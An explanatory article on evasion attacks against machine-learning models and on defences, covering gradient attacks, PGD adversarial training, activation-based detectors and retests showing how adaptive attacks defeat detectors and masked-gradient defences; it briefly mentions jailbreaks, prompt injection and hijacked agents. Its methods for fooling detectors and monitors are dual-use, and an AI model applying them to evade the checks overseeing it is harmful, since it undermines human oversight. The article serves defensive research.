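# Defences against evasion attacks: adversarial training, model monitoring and the detection of rarely used network connections

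## What an evasion attack is and how a defence is tested

An evasion attack changes the input to a trained machine-learning model so that the model gives a wrong answer or lets through something it should block. For example, a spammer rewords a message until the filter accepts it, or someone puts a few black and white stickers on a stop sign so that a vision system classifies it as a speed limit sign. The attacker doesn't change the model's weights, which are the numbers set in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. In the classic cases from image recognition, a person notices nothing odd about the altered image.

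*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the usual reference for terminology. It defines evasion as an attack that aims to produce samples whose classification can be switched to any class the attacker chooses, often with a minimal change. Its glossary is broader and includes any modified test input that causes "misclassification or misbehavior" once the model is in use. Jailbreaks (inputs that get a language model to give help its developer trained it to refuse) and prompt injection (instructions planted in material the model reads) fit the broader definition, but the taxonomy lists both under generative AI, separately from evasion.

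Poisoning happens earlier than evasion. The attacker slips bad examples into the training data or tampers with the weights, so the model is already faulty when training ends. One early poisoning attack fed a spam filter "spam" full of words from legitimate mail, and the filter then began to flag legitimate mail. Backdoor attacks involve both stages, because the attacker plants a trigger during training and shows it to the finished model later. The distinction matters to defenders because cleaning the training data does nothing against evasion, which doesn't depend on corrupted data.

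### How small changes add up

Most attacks on neural networks use two quantities from training, the loss and its gradient. The loss measures how wrong the model's output is for a given input and its correct label. The gradient lists how quickly the loss rises or falls as each number it depends on changes slightly. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to adjust them so that the loss falls. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input to change the input so that the loss rises. For an image, this gradient shows which pixels to brighten and which to darken to make the model more wrong.

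Without a limit on how much the input can change, evasion would be trivial, because an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Researchers therefore set a maximum size for the change, called the perturbation budget and written ε. The ℓ∞ measure of size is the largest change to any single feature, such as a pixel value. The ℓ2 measure is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If each of 1,000 features changes by 0.01, the ℓ∞ size is 0.01 and the ℓ2 size is about 0.32. If only one feature changes, by 0.32, the ℓ2 size is the same but the ℓ∞ size is 32 times larger. A claim of robustness is therefore hard to interpret without the measure and the budget.

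The budget is only a rough proxy for whether an input's meaning has stayed the same. Printed spectacle frames change many pixels by a large amount, yet they can mislead a face recognition system while people still recognise the wearer. Text cannot be changed in small steps from one word to the next, and disguised malware must still run.

A linear classifier shows why tiny changes to an input can change its class. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total, called the score, with a threshold. Suppose there are 1,000 features, each weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, and an attacker can change each feature by 0.01. Raising a feature with a positive weight adds 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 to the score, and so does lowering a feature with a negative weight. Changing all 1,000 features this way adds 1.0. If the threshold is 0, an input that scored −0.6 now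 scores 0.4 and is assigned to the other class.

Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If each feature goes up or down by 0.01 at the toss of a coin, the contributions mostly cancel, and the score typically shifts by about 0.03. The attacker's advantage comes entirely from choosing the directions of all thousand changes so that their contributions add up. A model that classifies grainy photographs accurately may therefore have no protection against a deliberate change of the same size.

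Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If a linear model has n features and an average weight size of m, an attack with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can change the score by up to ε × m × n. The possible change therefore grows with the number of features even when the budget per feature is fixed, and images have many features. They tested a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of images altered within a budget of 0.25, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A change of that size is visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

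The same method works approximately for a deep network. The attacker moves every pixel by ε in the direction given by the sign of the gradient. One such step, with ε at 0.007, roughly the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record, changed the class predicted by GoogLeNet, a strong image classifier of the time. Later attacks, such as projected gradient descent, take many small steps and keep the total change within the allowed limit. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. Vassilev and colleagues mention another possible explanation, compatible with the first, which is that models rely on features that do not match human perception.

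Computing the gradient exactly requires access to the model's weights, which a white-box attacker has. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, but this is less of a handicap than it sounds. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also build adversarial examples on a substitute model and use them against the target, because an input that fools one model often fools another.

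### Where the three defences sit

Adversarial training changes a model's weights with the aim of making it get altered inputs right. During training, the developer attacks the current version of the model, trains it on the resulting adversarial examples with their correct labels, and then attacks the updated version. The method relies on attacks after deployment being similar in kind and size to those used in training. Training against changes of 8/255 per pixel does not guarantee that the model will withstand changes of 16/255 or a rotated image. The method also takes a lot of computation, since every round of training needs a round of attacks, and it usually causes some loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs.

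Model monitoring changes the service around the model and leaves the weights unchanged. The operator watches inputs, outputs, query history or internal activity for signs of attack, and can then block a request, suspend an account or update the model. This assumes that attacks leave a trace, such as hundreds of nearly identical queries from one account, and that somebody acts on it in time. A white-box attacker who prepares an adversarial example offline and sends it once leaves much less evidence. In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for a security model of continuous monitoring and updating (NIST, 2026).

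The remaining defence monitors activity inside the network. Each neuron computes a value, its activation, and each connection multiplies that value by a weight and passes the product to a neuron in the next layer. Some connections contribute very little when the network handles ordinary inputs. If adversarial examples produce wrong answers through these rarely used connections, a detector can identify the unusual activity and reject the input without the network having to classify it correctly. Related detectors use the activations of whole layers. All of these detectors depend on successful attacks causing abnormal activity inside the network, which the definition of an evasion attack does not guarantee.

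### Measuring protection

The two basic measures of a classifier are clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs it classifies correctly, and robust accuracy, the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and 540 after the attack. Its clean accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 54%. Some papers count every wrong answer after the attack, which gives an attack success rate of 46%. Others count only the 900 images the model originally classified correctly, and since it now gets 360 of those wrong, the rate is 40%.

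The denominator of a success rate matters even more with language models, because an attacker can usually try again. An attacker whose attack works in 5% of attempts achieves about 40% of their goals with ten independent tries at each. The same defence therefore looks stronger when a paper reports success per attempt rather than per goal.

Measured robust accuracy also depends on the strength of the attack used to test it. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks to read handwritten digits, with and without adversarial examples. The ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the digits altered by their one-step attack, while the adversarially trained one misclassified 17.9% and was also slightly more accurate on unaltered digits. But when they tested the adversarially trained network on adversarial examples built on the ordinary one, its error rate was 19.6%. An attacker who knows the network's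 weights could use those same examples, so its true robust accuracy at that budget was at most 80.4%. Every published robust accuracy is likewise an upper bound that a better attack could lower, unless it comes with a mathematical proof.

Detectors need other measures. A detector gives each input a suspicion score and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. Flagging everything would catch every attack, so the useful measure is the detection rate (the share of attacks flagged) at a fixed false-positive rate (the share of harmless inputs flagged). The acceptable false-positive rate depends on traffic. If a service receives a million requests a day, 100 of them attacks, a detector that catches 90% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1% raises about 10,000 false alarms a day and 90 correct ones. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would still mean about 1,000 false alarms a day.

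Many papers instead report the area under the curve (AUC), where the curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The AUC equals the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless input, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. It is useful for comparing detectors without choosing a threshold, but it can mislead for the same reason. A detector that scores 2% of harmless inputs above every attack and the other 98% below every attack has an AUC of 0.98. Yet it catches no attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, because any threshold that flags only 1% of harmless inputs is higher than every attack's score.

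### Static tests and adaptive attacks

The measures above do not indicate what the attacker knew. A static test uses attacks that were fixed before the defence existed, or at least without regard to it. An adaptive attack is designed to defeat the particular defence being tested. Testing the same defence in these two ways can lead to opposite conclusions.

The linear classifier illustrates the reason. Suppose a detector watches 500 of the 1,000 features and flags an input when their combined contribution to the score differs from its normal value by more than a small tolerance. The original attack shifts every feature, which changes the watched features' contribution by 0.5, so the detection rate in a static test is 100%. An attacker who knows about the detector changes only the other 500 features. The score then moves by 0.5 instead of 1.0, which is still enough to push an input from −0.4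 across the threshold, and the detection rate is zero.

The detector in this invented case has some value, because it puts an input that scored −0.6 out of the attacker's reach. But the 100% figure described that benefit poorly, and only the adaptive attack measures its real size.

A static test can also overrate a defence that makes the gradient useless, for instance by inserting a step whose slope is zero almost everywhere. Researchers call this gradient masking. An off-the-shelf attack that relies on the gradient fails against such a defence, so robust accuracy looks high even though the adversarial examples still exist. Attackers can get around the defence by replacing the step with a smooth approximation, and Vassilev and colleagues list several defences broken this way.

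The taxonomy gives other examples of the same pattern. One pair of researchers bypassed 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples. A later group designed a separate attack for each of 13 published defences and got around all of them. The taxonomy describes a field with "a history of publishing defenses evaluated under relatively weak adversarial models", which stronger attacks then break. It advises anyone who proposes a defence to try hard to break it too. It concedes that this is difficult and slow, which is a fair part of the reason so many authors have not done it well.

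An all-knowing attacker is arguably a harsh standard, and the taxonomy itself describes white-box attacks as resting on very strong assumptions. A static test, however, measures protection only against people who reuse known attacks and never learn what defence they face. An adaptive attack that succeeds refutes a claim of robustness, but a failed one may only mean that nobody has yet found the right approach, because the result depends on the skill and patience of whoever designs the attack.

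### What NIST says of the defences

Adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification are the three approaches that have held up against evasion, according to the 2025 taxonomy. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. This gives a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain ℓ2 size can alter the answer, though typically for only some of the test inputs. Formal verification proves directly that no permitted change alters the answer, but the methods scale poorly to large networks and support only certain operations.

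Adversarial training and smoothing lower a model's accuracy, and verification takes a lot of computation. Vassilev and colleagues treat the tension between accuracy and robustness as inherent, and recommend judging a new defence on both together, because an improvement in one may hide a loss in the other. They regard building a model that resists evasion and keeps its accuracy as an open problem.

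The taxonomy is less favourable to detection, which is missing from the list of three. It cites a theoretical result that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly, so detection is not an easier alternative. It also cites an impossibility result for detecting unfamiliar inputs when they overlap with ordinary ones. This matters for any check of internal activity, because adversarial examples may come from the same distribution as ordinary data, and there may then be nothing unfamiliar to find. Both results concern detectors in general, however, so a particular detector could still work well enough against particular attackers at a tolerable false-positive rate.

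A draft successor to the 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* came out on 9 November 2026 under the same title. Hamin (2026) wrote it with four co-authors from the earlier edition. It is still arranged by type of method, stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and evasion is still among its keywords. The emphasis has moved to agents, which are systems in which a model acts through software tools. NIST (2026), in its bulletin on the draft, described the focus as attacks on "Agentic SI Systems" and their mitigations, with a new index of such attacks. SI stands for "Super Intelligence", which NIST now uses in place of the 2025 edition's "AI". A successful attack on an agent can do more than produce a wrong label. The 2025 edition already warned that a hijacked agent might run an attacker's code or leak data. The draft is open for comment until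 18 December 2026.

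## 2004 to 2018: from retrained spam filters to training on worst-case inputs

Spam filters were among the first machine-learning systems to face evasion attacks every day. Early filters worked well until spammers learned to insert words typical of legitimate mail and to break up suspicious words with punctuation. Developers then rebuilt the filters by hand, and spammers found new tricks. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) tried to automate the defender's side. They proposed predicting how a rational spammer would change messages to evade a given filter, and adapting the filter to those messages in advance.

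### A game between filter and spammer

They started with naive Bayes, then the standard spam filter. It gives each word a number based on how much more often the word occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the numbers for a message, and marks the message as spam if the total exceeds a threshold. The spammer gains something from each message that gets through, but each change reduces that gain. The spammer's best move is therefore to bring the total down to the threshold with the changes that reduce the gain least, as long as some gain remains. If a message is 3 points over the threshold and each of the best innocent words lowers the total by 0.5, six added words are enough. A spammer who finds it worthwhile to add up to 20 words will add these six.

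For each incoming message, the improved filter finds the spam messages that such a spammer would have turned into this one and adds up their probabilities. It therefore treats a message as suspicious if a few innocent words put it just under the threshold, since a spammer who makes as few changes as possible produces such messages.

Dalvi and colleagues tested the idea on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to it. Naive Bayes missed 94 of the spam messages when the spammer left them unchanged, and all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words. The improved filter missed 93 of the disguised messages and blocked no legitimate mail. It did less well when the spammer replaced words with synonyms, missing 164 messages, but naive Bayes missed 408.

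These figures come from a static test in which the simulated spammer attacked naive Bayes and had no information about the improved filter. The filter also depends heavily on spammers behaving as predicted. Taken literally, its formula assigns zero probability to undisguised spam that a spammer could profitably have disguised, so the filter might miss a message that it would have caught in disguise.

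The researchers also ran the game for several rounds, with the spammer attacking an imitation of the latest filter each time. The improved filter beat naive Bayes in every round, but its performance kept alternating between two levels. Words the spammer added in one round became signs of spam in the next, so the spammer dropped them, and a round later they counted as innocent again.

Both players in this game know each other's costs, and the spammer knows the filter's parameters exactly. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called this assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic. They used a more realistic threat model to study how an attacker could learn enough about a linear classifier to evade it, and showed on spam data that efficient methods exist.

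### Training for the worst deletion

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, included an attacker in the training procedure. The attacker deletes up to K features from each input by setting them to zero. A deleted feature might be a word that spammers have stopped using or a dead pixel in a camera.

In a linear classifier, each feature adds to or subtracts from the margin, which is the score in favour of the correct class. The most damaging deletion of K features removes those with the K largest positive contributions. Suppose four features contribute 3, 1, 1 and −1, for a margin of 4. Deleting the first leaves a margin of 1. Four contributions of 1 would also give a margin of 4, but deleting one would leave 3. A classifier trained on the margin that remains after the worst deletion therefore learns to spread its weight over many features.

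The method minimises ½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − mᵢ + sᵢ), where mᵢ is the margin of example i, sᵢ is the sum of its K largest contributions, and C sets the balance between fitting the data and keeping the weights w small. Any local minimum is also the global minimum, so a computer can solve this problem exactly. It is much larger than the problem for an ordinary support vector machine (SVM), a standard linear classifier of the period, so the method was practical only up to about a thousand examples with a thousand features.

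Globerson and Roweis compared their classifier with an SVM on twelve pairs of easily confused handwritten digits, with 50 training images per digit. As they deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels in each image, their classifier's error rate rose more slowly than the SVM's. Their classifier also did better on a collection of 4,601 emails, even with nothing deleted. On a second collection, from one author's mailbox, this advantage disappeared after about 20 deletions, when both classifiers were no better than always guessing the more common class.

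The model was trained against the worst possible deletions, though, but tested on random ones. The experiments are therefore better evidence of robustness to accidental failures, such as broken sensors, than to deliberate evasion by spammers. The lasting contribution was to formulate training as a problem in which the defender chooses the weights that minimise the loss under the attacker's most damaging permitted changes.

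### Malicious PDF files

The attacks so far worked on linear or nearly linear classifiers. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; presented in 2013) described an attack on any classifier whose score changes smoothly with its input. The attack starts from a malicious sample, follows the gradient of the score downhill, and stops at a set distance from that sample.

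They tried it on detectors of malicious PDF files, using 500 malicious and 500 harmless files. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 structural keywords occurred in a file. Removing an object from a PDF tends to break the file, but adding one is easy, so the simulated attacker could only increase the counts. The researchers set each detector to flag 0.5% of harmless files and measured how many malicious ones it missed.

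The attack almost always evaded the linear SVM after 5 to 10 additions. An attacker who didn't know the detector's weights, but trained a substitute on only 100 files labelled by querying the real detector, succeeded only slightly less often. An SVM with a curved decision boundary took more additions to evade.

Neural networks seemed much more robust than either SVM. Biggio and colleagues traced this to flat regions in the networks' scores, where the gradient is close to zero and an attack that follows it stops after a few steps. When they added a second term to the attack to pull samples across these regions towards the features of known legitimate files, it evaded the networks far more often. This was an early case of a useless gradient making a model look robust, and researchers were misled in the same way for years afterwards.

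Later studies of PDF detectors relaxed the assumptions about the attacker. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) surveys this work, including gradient attacks that succeeded under more realistic conditions and black-box attacks that use genetic algorithms and need many queries. The countermeasures that Biggio and colleagues suggested included adding attack samples to the training set. They expected any such improvement to increase false alarms.

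### Deep networks and cheap attacks

Researchers expected malware detectors and spam filters to need defending, because people deliberately try to evade them. They were more surprised to find the same weakness in image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it to a chosen wrong class. They found such a change for every image they tried on every network. In one demonstration, AlexNet, the best-known image classifier of the time, labelled a series of slightly altered photographs as ostriches.

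The search used numerical optimisation to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss for the wrong class, while keeping every pixel within the valid brightness range. It adjusted the weighting until it found a small change that made the network output the wrong class.

The altered images often fooled other networks too. On handwritten digits, the researchers built adversarial examples on a network with 200 units per hidden layer, and a network with 100 units per layer misclassified 20.3% of them. It misclassified none of the images with random noise added, even though the noise was larger than the average adversarial change. Some examples also fooled networks trained on entirely different images, so the flaw could not be specific to one training run.

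Szegedy and colleagues also made the first attempt at adversarial training for deep networks. They mixed a pool of adversarial examples into the training data and constantly replaced part of the pool with new ones. The network's error on ordinary digits fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a similar network trained with a standard penalty on large weights. They treated this as a way to improve ordinary accuracy and did not report accuracy under attack. The optimisation used to generate the adversarial examples was slow, which made larger experiments difficult.

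In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues removed that obstacle with a one-step method that needs one gradient computation per image. They trained a network on the average of its losses on each original image and on an adversarial version, which they recomputed from the current weights.

A control experiment showed that the benefit of adversarial training depended on the direction of the changes. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained the same kind of network on digits with each pixel randomly raised or lowered by the full budget, it misclassified 86.2% of the adversarial examples, compared with 17.9% after adversarial training. Random changes rarely produce a difficult input for the network to train on.

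### Why one-step training looked robust

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied adversarial training to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They used a variant of the one-step attack that pushes an image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. Half of each training batch consisted of adversarial examples. They varied the limit on the size of the change at random from image to image, because networks trained with a fixed limit had become robust only to changes of that exact size.

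Adversarial training protected the network against the one-step attack but not against two multi-step attacks. Under the one-step attack with a budget of 8/255, it raised accuracy from 27.2% to 74.5%, while lowering accuracy on unaltered images by less than one percentage point, to 77.6%. Kurakin and colleagues then repeated the attack in many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time. With the same budget, the trained network's accuracy was 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for an ordinary network. Under a second multi-step attack, the trained network was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one, at 23.5% compared with 26.4%.

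Kurakin and colleagues also found that some one-step tests overstate robustness because of an effect they called label leaking. Some one-step attacks use the correct label to compute the change to an image, and a single step makes that change simple and predictable. A network can learn to recognise the change and infer the label from it. Networks trained and tested on such examples were sometimes more accurate on attacked images than on unaltered ones, although an effective attack should lower accuracy. The effect disappeared with attacks that do not use the correct label. Their main experiment used an attack of this kind, so label leaking does not explain the gap between the one-step and multi-step results.

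*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) offers an explanation for the gap. The one-step attack relies on the loss rising in a roughly straight line from the original image to the edge of the budget. Because the attack computes its training examples from the network's own gradient, training can reduce the loss on them in two ways. The network can become robust to all changes within the budget, or its loss can become so sharply curved around each image that the gradient points in a direction that doesn't help the attack. The second way is easier, but it leaves harmful inputs within the budget, close to where the one-step attack lands.

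The measurements fitted this account. Tramèr and colleagues compared the losses reached by a one-step attack and a multi-step attack on the same 1,000 images. The one-step attack reached 19% of the multi-step attack's loss on an ordinary network, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The gradient was larger on average after training, but it was no longer a useful guide to where the loss was high.

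Attacks that avoided the network's own gradient confirmed the problem. At a budget of 16/256, the trained network misclassified 26.6% of examples built on itself but 36.3% of those built on a different, undefended network, so an attacker without access to its weights did better than one with access. Undefended networks also found examples built on the trained network comparatively easy to classify, which showed that training had weakened the attack. The researchers likened this to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective in an unintended way.

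Their remedy was to also train on adversarial examples built on other, fixed networks, whose gradients the network in training cannot affect. A network trained this way won the first round of a 2017 competition on defences, in which entrants attacked it without access to its weights. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed out that this approach does not defend against a white-box attacker, because a multi-step attack still reliably finds adversarial examples.

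One-step training may still have been viable. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) proposed three additional penalties that discourage the misleading gradient, and reported robustness to one-step and multi-step attacks with less computation. But by then most of the field had followed Mądry and colleagues and accepted the extra computation of using a stronger attack during training.

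### Training on the worst case

Mądry and colleagues began with a statement of what a robust classifier should achieve, and only then chose an attack. They wanted the weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In this formula, x is an input, y its correct label, δ the attacker's change, ε the perturbation budget, L the loss and E the average over the data. In the inner part, the attacker looks for the permitted change that makes the loss as large as possible, while in the outer part the defender chooses weights that keep the average of this largest loss small. If the largest loss for an input is close to zero, no permitted change can cause an error on that input.

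The structure is the same as in worst-case feature deletion and has a long history in statistics. The new contribution was evidence that it could work for deep networks, where nobody can solve either part exactly.

The inner part is easy for a linear classifier, so a small example can show a full training step. Suppose the weights are w = (2, −1), the input is x = (0.3, 0.1) and its correct label is +1. The score is 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5, which is positive, so the classification is correct. The attacker can change each feature by up to 0.2. Because the first weight is positive and the second negative, the attacker lowers the score most by lowering the first feature and raising the second. This gives the worst-case input (0.1, 0.3), which has a score of 2 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.3 = −0.1 and is therefore misclassified.

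The worst-case score can be calculated without a search. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that it always equals the clean score minus ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which here is 0.5 − 0.2 × 3 = −0.1.

The defender now trains on the worst-case input with its correct label. For logistic regression with label +1, the loss at a score s is log(1 + e⁻ˢ). A gradient step with step size 1 adds 1/(1 + eˢ) times the input to the weights. At s = −0.1 this multiplier is about 0.525, so the step adds (0.0525, 0.1575). The new weights are about (2.05, −0.84).

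The clean score at x rises slightly to 0.53, and the sum of the absolute weights falls from 3 to about 2.9. Together these raise the worst-case score from −0.1 to about −0.05. A second step of the same kind raises it to just above zero, so no change within the budget can then make the classifier wrong about this input.

An ordinary training step on the unaltered input would have given weights of about (2.11, −0.96). The clean score would have been a little higher, at 0.54, but the sum of the weights' absolute values would also have been higher, and the worst-case score would have reached only −0.08. Adversarial training made the classifier rely less on its second feature, which the attacker was exploiting, while ordinary training would mostly have made it more confident.

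### Projected gradient descent

In a deep network the gradient changes direction from place to place, so one step is no longer enough to find the worst input. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats a simple cycle. It starts from a random point within the budget around the original image and computes the gradient of the loss there. It moves every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. If a pixel has now moved further than ε from its original value, the method brings it back to the limit, which is the "projection" in the name. Then it computes a new gradient at the new point. In symbols,

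xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

where Π is the projection back into the budget. For their experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, ε was 8/255 and α was 2/255, and training used seven steps.

The outer step then treats the resulting image as an ordinary training example, computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and adjusting them to lower the loss. But the worst-case image depends on the weights and will shift when they change, so this adjustment might not lower the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation theory, shows that for smooth functions the shift can be ignored, so adjusting the weights using the gradient at the worst case also lowers the worst-case loss. Real networks are not smooth enough for the theorem to apply, and PGD finds the worst case only approximately. The researchers therefore relied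 on experiment, and found that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

They also had to check that PGD was finding inputs close to the worst case. For several images, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended in many different places, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that a network robust to PGD would be robust to any attack that relies on gradients. The evidence made this reasonable but did not prove it, and they acknowledged that isolated inputs with a much higher loss might exist.

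The size of the network mattered. Small networks that could learn to classify unaltered images well sometimes assigned every image to the same class when trained against PGD. For the main CIFAR-10 result, Mądry and colleagues used a version of a standard network with layers ten times as wide.

This network's clean accuracy was 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after PGD training. The PGD-trained network's robust accuracy was 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against the seven-step PGD used in training, and 45.8% against a 20-step version. Attacks were less effective when the attacker didn't have the network's weights. Examples built on a separately trained copy of the robust network reduced its accuracy to 64.2%, and examples built on an ordinary network barely affected it.

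Results on handwritten digits were much better, with 98.8% accuracy on clean images and 89.3% under the strongest attack at a budget of 0.3. But Tramèr and colleagues noted that turning every pixel fully black or white gives similar robustness on digits without any adversarial training, so the CIFAR-10 figure is more informative. Mądry and colleagues called that figure "still far from satisfactory", and later work raised it considerably.

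### The 2018 retest

Once PGD and similar attacks had become the standard test, researchers published a series of defences that appeared to withstand them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine papers accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, all of which claimed robustness to white-box attacks without a mathematical proof. The three researchers designed attacks for the particular defences and kept to the perturbation budget each paper had set.

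"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (2018) examined nine defences. Seven relied on what the paper called obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that results from how a defence is built. The paper's new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

Some of the defences shattered the gradient by including a step with no usable slope. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, so a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so the computed gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues ran the defence normally but used a smooth approximation of this step when computing the gradient. The approximate gradients were slightly wrong, so the attack needed more steps, but it still worked.

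Other defences added randomness, such as resizing and padding each image by a random amount. An attack tuned to one random draw fails on the next. The retest averaged the gradient over many draws to find changes to the image that fool the model under most of them. The designers of the resizing defence had dismissed a stronger attack of this sort as "computationally impossible".

A third group passed the image through a long chain of computations before classifying it, usually to move it closer to what a generative model considered a normal image. Gradients tend to shrink towards zero or grow out of control over such a chain. The retest again used approximations, or searched among the images that the cleaning step would leave unchanged.

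The table compares the accuracy under attack that some of the original papers reported with the figures from the retest.

| Defence | Images | Original paper | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding alone | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Compressing or rebuilding the image | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
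| PixelDefend (cleaning with a generative model) | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| PGD adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 45.8% | 47% |

The partial success was against Defense-GAN, a cleaning method tested on handwritten digits, where the attack worked 45% of the time. One of the seven defences was a detector, and it missed high-confidence adversarial examples that were not designed to evade it.

Thermometer encoding weakened adversarial training when its designers combined the two. The combination scored 30% in the retest, well below PGD training alone. The designers had used an attack that worked poorly against the encoding, so the network was never trained on strong adversarial examples.

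The two defences whose claims held up were both forms of adversarial training. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) describes training a second network partly on adversarial examples generated by a multi-step attack on a first. The paper tested this defence with a strong attack and claimed only about 16% accuracy at a budget of 0.015. The other defence, PGD training, exceeds 70% at the same budget, so it was the only one of the nine to keep a large measured benefit.

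PGD training held up in the retest for two reasons. It doesn't block or scramble gradients, so gradient attacks work normally on the trained network and succeed on about half of the images. Its training examples were also close to the strongest that anyone knew how to make, which left little room for a better attack. The retest's accuracy figure of 47% is slightly higher than the original 45.8%, which means only that the retest's attack was no stronger than the one the designers had already used.

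Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that a defence may be hiding its gradient:

- One-step attacks do better than multi-step ones.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some inputs.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

The second sign had already appeared in the paper that introduced thermometer encoding. The adversarially trained version was 80% accurate against a white-box attack but only 67% accurate against examples built on another network.

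The list was useful, but other researchers began to treat it as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argued that this was a mistake, especially for defences that inject random noise into the network. A defence can show none of the five signs and still owe its apparent robustness to obfuscated gradients. The original list came with a warning that the signs might not cover every case.

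Athalye and colleagues noted in 2018 that PGD training only on ℓ∞ changes gives limited protection against changes measured in other ways, and that earlier attempts on ImageNet had run into difficulties. One obstacle was the amount of computation, since every attack step requires another forward and backward pass through the network. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) reported the first PGD training at ImageNet scale, which took 53 machines in parallel.

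## 2016 to 2021: detectors that read neuron activity

Attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly had mostly failed, so from 2016 several groups tried to detect and reject tampered inputs instead. This looked easier because the system did not have to work out what the original input showed.

This approach assumes that a tampered input produces unusual neuron activity. Eniser, Christakis and Wüstholz (2020), in *RAID*, gave the usual argument. A photograph and its adversarial copy look the same but receive different labels, so their activations must differ in the last layer, and therefore also in some earlier layers. That is true, but a detector in use never sees the original photograph, so it can only compare the input with ordinary images in general. If an attack makes a network label a cat as a dog, the activations may be normal for a dog even though they are unusual for a cat.

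In *Can the state of relevant neurons in a deep neural networks serve...*, Granda, Tuytelaars and Oramas (2020) ran ordinary and adversarial CIFAR-10 images through a network and measured how far each image's activations were from the average for a class. Adversarial images were closer to the average of the class they imitated than images of other classes were. The researchers still built a detector, hoping that a small set of neurons important to that class would reveal the attack.

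### Ten detectors and three kinds of attacker

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, retested ten detectors from seven recent papers. Three trained a neural network to tell adversarial examples from ordinary images. Another three used principal component analysis, which describes data by the directions in which it varies most. Two applied other statistical tests. Of the last two, one blurred the image and the other switched off random neurons, because an adversarial example often loses its effect after such changes.

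Carlini and Wagner considered three levels of attacker knowledge:

- A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector and attacks the bare classifier.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how its designers trained it, but has to practise on a substitute trained on different data.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker also has the detector's parameters.

At every level they used the same strong attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. They reported the average ℓ2 size of the change as well as the success rate, so a detector could get some credit for forcing the attacker to make larger changes.

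Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed, even against the zero-knowledge attacker. One detector read the activations of the network's inner layers and caught 99% of the examples made with simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also flagged 28% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Another detector applied principal component analysis to the inner layers and flagged over 90% of ordinary images. A statistical test for comparing sets of images could not distinguish adversarial CIFAR-10 images from ordinary ones, even with 10,000 images in the set.

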